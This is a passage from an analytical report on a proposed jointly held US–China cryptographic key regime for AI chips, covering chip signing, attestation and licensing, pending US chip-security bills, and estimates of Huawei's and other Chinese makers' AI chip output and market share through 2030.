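# Chinese-made AI chips and the reach of a jointly held US–China key regime

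## What is a shared chip-key regime, and which chips can it govern?

A joint key regime is a proposed arrangement in which the United States and China would jointly hold the cryptographic keys that control certain functions inside AI chips. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA's GPUs are the best-known American examples, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese one. Under the regime, a chip would accept some instructions, such as a new limit on the size of training runs, only if both governments had approved them. No such regime exists, but there are a few technical proposals, some commercial security features that one could build on, and a group of bills in the US Congress with a narrower aim.

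The case for a shared key regime starts with distrust between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states will not restrain their own AI development without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same, and that the openness this requires could expose national secrets. A neutral inspector could solve this, but the large powers are unlikely to agree on one, so chips that check compliance themselves might do the job instead.

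However, the joint keys work only in chips that contain a mechanism that responds to them. These are called keyed chips, and all others are unkeyed. China buys a growing share of its AI chips from Chinese makers, and none of those chips is keyed.

### How a maker keeps control of a chip it has sold

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and manages its memory, power and links to other chips. Firmware loads before any of the customer's code, so an attacker who replaced it would control all the software that runs on top of it. Chip makers prevent this with digital signatures. The maker generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a piece of code, and anyone with the public key can check that signature.

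At the factory, the maker stores the public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the chip's read-only memory or in fuses that cannot be reset. The root of trust is the small, hard-to-alter part of the chip that checks signatures before any firmware runs. When the chip powers on, the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes) and uses the stored public key to check that the signature matches it. If the check fails, the firmware does not run, so even an owner with the chip in hand cannot load code that the maker has not signed without attacking the silicon itself.

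Signing lets the maker block new code, but its power over chips already sold is limited. Signatures on older firmware remain valid, and an owner can often decline an update. To control a chip after sale, the maker or a government needs an additional mechanism, and the same keys can support two.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or activity, which an outsider can check. Each chip has its own private key, and the maker issues a certificate vouching for it. An outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with hashes of its firmware, all signed with its key. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't reuse an old answer. The outsider then compares the hashes with the maker's list of approved ones. NVIDIA already runs a commercial remote attestation service that checks its data-centre GPUs this way. Intel's Trust Authority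 service, which verifies cloud machines for customers, checks the main processor's evidence itself but passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, so outsiders still rely on NVIDIA to verify its chips.

The other is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. The licence specifies the chip, the permitted use and an end date, and the chip checks it against a clock or counter that the owner cannot wind back. The issuer can therefore stop or slow the chip simply by not renewing its licence.

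NVIDIA opposes this kind of control. It states that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, and its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that building them in would create single points of failure for adversaries to exploit. The piece cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s, as a warning. Two federal agencies each held half of every Clipper chip's key so that neither could eavesdrop alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the scheme without either half, because splitting a key between two holders does not protect against a flaw in the chip itself.

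### Two signatures instead of one

The simplest form of joint custody is a two-of-two scheme. The chip stores two public keys, one American and one Chinese, and rejects any instruction not signed by both states, so either state can block an instruction. Engineers can also split a single private key into shares, so that the two states must cooperate to produce a signature and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

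A k-of-n scheme allows more than two key-holders, and any k of the n holders can approve a decision. If the United States, China and an international agency hold keys in a two-of-three scheme, a disagreement between the two states no longer causes deadlock, because the agency can side with one of them. But the agency and either state could then impose a rule on the other state. Each state keeps its veto only if k equals n, because with any lower threshold the other n − 1 holders can approve a decision without it.

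Designers who want to include third parties and still give the United States and China a veto each would have to weight the shares. Suppose the two states hold three shares each, three other parties hold one each, and the threshold is seven of the nine. If either state refuses, the remaining parties have only six shares, but the two states and any one other party have seven. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both consensus among approvers and supermajorities as ways to decide rule changes.

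A veto's power depends on what happens when one state refuses to sign. If firmware and licences never expire, withholding a signature only keeps the current rules in place. If they expire every three months, either state can disable every keyed chip in the world, including its rival's, by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie's remedies include making firmware and licences last longer when the parties disagree, and having a baseline set of rules to fall back on, which they liken to a bill of rights.

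Suppose the two governments agree to lower the limit on computing power for a single training run. American engineers draft the new firmware and send the source code to their Chinese counterparts. Each side reads the code and compiles it on its own machines. If the build process is reproducible, both get the same file with the same hash, and a mismatch is a warning that someone has secretly added something. Each government then signs the hash inside a hardware security module, a device that can use a private key without releasing it.

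The file and its two signatures can travel to data centres over the open internet, since any alteration would invalidate the signatures. The chip checks the American and Chinese signatures. It also checks that the file's version number is higher than that of its current firmware, which stops an owner from going back to laxer rules. It then installs the file and restarts, and either government can request an attestation that the new version is in place. If only Beijing had signed, the chip would have kept its old firmware. These steps all use standard cryptography, but no chip yet requires these two signatures.

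### The flexHEG design

The fullest published design for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in three parts for ARIA, a British government research-funding agency. It has two main components. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the processor, the AI chip and its memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the chip's statements. The circuit can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

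In its mildest use, a flexHEG only verifies what chips have done. Guarantee processors in many chips would pool their records and confirm, for instance, that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure. The owner could also load firmware that enforces rules, such as requiring a valid licence above some computing threshold. Petrie and colleagues leave open who writes the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, so a joint key regime is one of many ways to configure a flexHEG. In one of their examples, a chip needs several states' approval before a large new training run. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months.

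Some parts of such a regime are already in commercial use, including signed firmware, attestation and confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware so that even a machine's operator cannot read it. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on GPUs could not yet handle jobs spread over several GPUs. Intel's documentation now lists attestation for several GPUs at once, though this falls short of securing a training run across thousands. Aarne and Petrie point to open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible foundations, but warn that commercial security modules seldom face the kind of attacker a treaty would have to assume.

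The rest is still only a proposal. No AI chip on the market has a guarantee processor of this kind, or an enclosure that both governments would trust to withstand attack by a state laboratory. The two sides also have not agreed on a production line to monitor, although Aarne and Petrie outline several ways to get there, including designs in which each side supplies a component. Petrie and colleagues, who are themselves proposing the system, are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

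### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling, is the closest US law has come to requiring governance functions in AI chips. The Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text as introduced, presents these functions as a way to detect diversion and so allow larger shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, in which a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged with allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

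The committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and that periodic on-site audits would count. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill at length. Exported chips would need a mechanism within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill. The Commerce Department could later require stronger mechanisms, but Rehman calculates that these might not be compulsory for about four years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the measure would need about $12 million in appropriated spending through 2031.

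The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The final text was due within days, and none of the three was yet law. A fourth bill, which would create a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling, passed the Senate unanimously in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

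The most technical option under the Chip Security Act is location verification by "ping". A server at a known site sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 100 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). The Georgetown research centre CSET estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

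The chip industry's position has been shifting. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could do the tracking. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software verifies the location and identity of chips and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

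Location verification and joint control can share the same machinery, since both need a chip that can sign statements nobody else can forge. US export enforcers would use a location check to learn roughly where a chip is. China has no part in the process, and the chip keeps computing whatever the result. Under a joint key regime, the US and China would both have to consent to every decision about what a chip may do. Passing the Chip Security Act would make American chips somewhat easier to adapt for joint keys, but it would not create any joint keys.

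### Chips that no American key reaches

Congress can impose conditions on NVIDIA's exports because NVIDIA is an American company selling products under American export law. Neither those conditions nor the key mechanism in NVIDIA's chips applies to Huawei's Ascend chips. Any signature check in an Ascend uses keys that Huawei chose, so a signature made in Washington would have no effect on it. Even if both governments had the regime built into every NVIDIA chip, neither would gain any new control over Ascend chips.

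Aarne and Petrie list secret production of chips without the mechanism, and stockpiling of legal ones, among the ways to defeat a flexHEG system. In response, they propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They think small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not matter much, because the most powerful models need far more. But established Chinese companies make unkeyed chips openly and in large numbers, with state support and partly to escape American control.

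Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group based in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend chips and the large clusters in which it sells them. The US has heavily restricted trade with Huawei since 2019. Cambricon, which researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in Beijing in 2016, specialises in AI accelerators. T-Head is the chip-design arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and supplies Alibaba's data centres. Kunlunxin began as the in-house chip unit of the search company Baidu, which spun it out in 2021. It now also sells to outside customers. Hygon started with server processors based on technology licensed from the American company AMD and has since added AI accelerators.

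These companies design chips, and most chip designers hire a foundry to make them. China's largest foundry is SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation in Shanghai, which makes Huawei's recent Ascend processors. Export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so it produces its best chips with older tools. SMIC manufactures the circuits its customers design. Huawei, Cambricon and the other designers, along with the Chinese government, which regulates them, therefore decide whether a Chinese chip has a root of trust controlled by joint keys.

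## How much AI computing power can China manufacture?

The more computing power Chinese designers can produce, the more it matters whether joint keys control their chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest of these designers, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as NVIDIA. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4% of that of NVIDIA's chips.

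Making an AI chip takes three main steps. A foundry prints logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on wafers. A memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and HBM side by side on a base that connects them. The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips, and in China that is currently HBM.

### Logic dies

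SMIC makes its best chips on processes called N+2 and N+3, which belong to the 7 nm class. Names like "7 nm" once referred to a physical measurement but are now only labels for a generation of technology. SMIC's older lithography machines need repeated exposures to make its finest patterns, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is half the density of the process that TSMC, NVIDIA's Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for the new Rubin generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser than N+3, and doubts that SMIC will get past the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030.

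SMIC also has trouble with yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as the die grows. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's reporting that about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work, which is roughly in line with that example.

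Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and about 35% of the smaller ones. But the 950 does less arithmetic per second than the chip it replaces. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, McGuire says this decline may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at scale, and that TSMC made most or all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips.

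TSMC certainly made many of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. That is enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to use up this stockpile within nine months, so by now it should depend almost entirely on SMIC for dies.

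SMIC probably has enough capacity to make the logic dies for Huawei's AI chips. Patel and colleagues put its output at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and call these figures conservative. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million logic dies. A standard wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of that size. Even if only 20% worked, Huawei would need a little over 6,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below. Huawei's phone chips and Cambricon's accelerators share the same production lines, but Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

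### Memory

A large AI model has to read huge amounts of data from memory for every word it produces, and if the memory is slow, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by moving data over a very wide connection to the processor. Three companies dominate the market for advanced HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

Huawei relied on foreign HBM in 2025. On 2 December 2024, the US announced controls on HBM sales to China, but it did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put total Chinese purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

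Epoch AI calculates that Huawei had about 45 million GB of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 of its 910C chips after assembly losses. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB at 16 GB each. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 of the older 910Bs with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB, but Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails during assembly, so making them would have used about 122 million GB.

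Epoch AI adds 150,000 more to account for HBM smuggled in during 2025, which would have left more of the stockpile unused. It infers the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls the result highly speculative. On this estimate, Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026.

China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker, and a smaller company called XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of that expansion comes too late for this year's chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and concludes that this is enough for about 240,000 chips.

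Huawei has also designed a chip that probably doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data per second to and from its memory, and the 950PR only 1.6. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own HBM technology, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT already makes in volume. Epoch's evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

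The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic, so slow memory matters less than in decode, when the model generates its answer piece by piece. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

### Packaging

Packaging is less of a constraint for now. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI considers this one of China's strengths. But AI chips are harder to package, and Tom's Hardware notes that China has no equivalent of CoWoS, TSMC's technique for mounting logic dies and HBM close together. If a package fails, the maker also loses the working dies and memory inside it.

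Making HBM requires a separate packaging step to stack the memory dies and connect them vertically. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned in January 2026 that this step could limit China's HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough suitable dies.

### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the on-paper performance of one NVIDIA H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides its speed in FP8, a format that uses 8-bit numbers, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 runs at about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no native support for FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in the 16-bit format instead. Epoch AI's total works out to about 0.79 H100e per 910C.

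| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC (240,000 units), smuggled HBM (80,000) | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All Ascend chips | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

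NVIDIA will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e, or about 3.9 each. The average Ascend has about 15% of the computing power of the average NVIDIA chip. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, so its total output of computing power is a little under 4% of NVIDIA's. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is still only 6%.

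The unit count is less certain than it looks because half of it comes from a single sales plan. In March 2026, two people told Reuters that Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 950PRs this year, according to The Standard's *Huaweis new AI chip find favour with ByteDance Alibaba*. Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weak confirmation because that figure is also Huawei's expectation.

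The gap in computing power is probably wider in practice than the H100e figures suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% on paper. Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers helping on site. The 950PR's slow memory also makes it a poor choice for many jobs, although it counts as much as the 950DT in the table.

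Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends into one high-speed network, while NVIDIA's standard rack links 72 GPUs. This helps with some kinds of work, such as running models that can be split across many chips. But Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge its largest systems.

### Why other forecasts differ

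In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that without smuggled memory, Huawei could make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. That is far below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, but the two nearly agree on the supply of Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks is enough for 240,000 chips. They differ on what other memory Huawei could use. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They also thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models, whereas half of Epoch AI's total is 950PRs, which use it. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which shows how far memory lags behind logic.

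McGuire's two scenarios lie on either side of Epoch AI's estimate. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, with less than 3% of the computing power NVIDIA produces. In the aggressive case, it makes 2 million, with about 4%. McGuire deliberately chose assumptions that favor Huawei, to argue that its progress gives the US no reason to loosen export controls.

Estimates for 2025 vary more, even though the year is over. The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, McGuire's median case is 400,000, and both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis put Huawei alone at about 800,000. In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes" (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This fits the higher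 estimates more easily, though Huawei will have made some of those chips in 2026.

Some of the disagreement arises because some figures count dies and others count chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including those for about 600,000 910Cs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. At two dies per chip, that is up to about 800,000 chips.

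*China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, has the highest headline figure. It forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and take about 13% of the world market. That share covers all Chinese makers, not just Huawei, and counts chips shipped regardless of how powerful they are, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of under 4% for Huawei's computing power.

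### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Cambricon wants to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Up to 300,000 would be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. The 690 performs over 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 196 GB of HBM, according to the brokerage Guohai Securities, as cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. That makes it worth about 0.71 H100e by Epoch AI's method, more than an Ascend 950. If all 300,000 were 690s, they would add about 210,000 H100e.

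Limited HBM supply makes this unlikely. The 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM need about 23 million GB. Epoch AI leaves the remaining quarter of CXMT's HBM for all other Chinese designers. That would be roughly 7 million GB, enough for about 35,000 Cambricon 690s. Cambricon would have to get the rest of its HBM from old stock or smugglers, and it also faces low yields at SMIC.

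Less information is available on other companies. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller GPU maker, has doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 chips this year, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). DIGITIMES's total also includes T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of the AI computing power made by Chinese companies. If so, Chinese companies together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, just under 5% of NVIDIA's output. This is probably the best available estimate of the unkeyed computing power that China's own chip industry adds in a year.

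### Signs that memory is getting scarcer

Huawei's chip prices rose sharply in the second half of 2026. On 10 September, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months depending on the contract. A week later, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, put the increase at 60% and said that Huawei had blamed tight component supply in messages to customers. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which NVIDIA's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the ratio is more than six if the B300's price has not changed.

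Reuters attributes the price increases to the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers often buy on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. But demand must have played a part too. The price of the 950PR has risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and if Epoch AI is right, the chip contains no HBM. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate of total 950DT production for 2026.

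Epoch AI may also have been too optimistic about CXMT. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. CXMT had planned to launch HBM3, the type the 950DT needs, in the first half of 2026. A weaker source, Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that CXMT had not placed any orders for mass production by the middle of the year. If Huawei could not make any 950DTs with Chinese HBM this year, its output would fall by about 120,000 H100e, or 14%.

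Huawei's next chip may depend even more on foreign memory. In November, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves (summarised in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). US rules ban exports of HBM on its own to China, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have HBM mounted beside processors too weak for data centres, ship the packages to Hong Kong, and remove the memory once it reaches the mainland.

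A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The 950DT has four HBM stacks. If a unit is one stack, the memory for a single chip would cost about $16,000, more than 40% of the chip's new price. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

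Huawei is also designing its own HBM. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, Huawei's researchers will present a version at a conference in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. A wider connection can carry the same amount of data with each pin running more slowly, which would suit China, whose memory dies are behind the leaders'. But Huawei still needs a company to make the memory in volume. The design requires bonding five whole wafers together, so the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before stacking them.

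### Production through 2030

Epoch AI has also modelled what Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. In 2026 this comes to about 120,000 H100e, half a percent of NVIDIA's output. By 2028 CXMT should be devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, and Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year. But NVIDIA would be making nearly 100 million by then, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of NVIDIA's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, NVIDIA's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's.

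Between 2026 and 2028, memory becomes a much smaller problem for Huawei, while the weakness of its chips becomes a bigger one. Epoch AI breaks Huawei's gap with NVIDIA into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the ratios are 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times.

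SMIC's process is the main cause of that weakness. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, which would make the Ascend 970 of 2028 four times as powerful as the 950. Since SMIC's next process adds only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies have lower yields, and larger packages are harder to assemble. NVIDIA is also enlarging its packages, and it starts from much denser silicon. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's on-paper lead per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, and McGuire gets 17 from the two companies' roadmaps.

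Huawei's long-term plan is to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking logic dies vertically, a technique called LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. With 800 mm² dies and the same defect density, only 1% to 2% of stacks will. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, and NVIDIA is likely to ship stacked logic on a far denser process in 2028.

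The near-term roadmap has moved faster than Epoch AI expected. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (杨 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The 960 is twice as powerful as the 950, so it would be the first Ascend to match the H100 on paper. But while HBM limits production, an earlier launch will raise output only if Huawei can find memory for the new chip.

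More smuggling would raise Huawei's output, but not enough to close the gap with NVIDIA. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of NVIDIA's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and the Shenzhen broker's price per gigabyte is several times higher.

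In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2028. The calculation is rough because it depends on the performance and memory of the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has not published specifications.

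## How much of the computing power China uses would carry the keys?

Coverage is the share of a given pool of computing power that comes from chips with the keys built in. Nobody sells such chips yet, so coverage is zero everywhere today. If American companies had to build the keys into every new AI chip and Chinese companies left them out, coverage of China's computing power would depend on how much of it comes from new American chips.

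The share depends heavily on which chips are counted. Analysts expect American companies to win about a fifth of China's AI chip market in 2026, so the keys could cover around 20% of new sales. The share would be lower for years among all the chips installed in China, because the older American chips have no keys either. It could be close to 100% for new chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, because nearly all of those are American.

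### American and Chinese shares of new sales

Companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Reuters saw and Khaleej Times published in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). NVIDIA shipped 2.2 million of them (55%), AMD about 160,000 (4%) and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%). Huawei alone shipped about 812,000, which supports the higher estimates of its 2025 output. T-Head shipped 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon about 116,000 each.

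NVIDIA's share has since dropped sharply, to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). NVIDIA shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. AMD and the smaller Chinese makers shared the remaining 19%, so the total American share was between 34% and 53%. It was probably near the bottom of that range, unless AMD has grown a lot since 2025.

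The brokerage Bernstein expects a much steeper fall. It forecasts that Huawei will have about 50% of the market in 2026, AMD 12% and NVIDIA 8%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). That would put the American share at 20%. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a similar forecast from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, with another 23% going to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

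Even for 2025, reports of NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market differ. TMTPost gives Bernstein's estimate as 54%, while the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) gives it as about 40%. Bernstein may have revised the number after the year ended. In the AP story, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the market before export controls shut it out.

### Why cards, dollars and computing power give different shares

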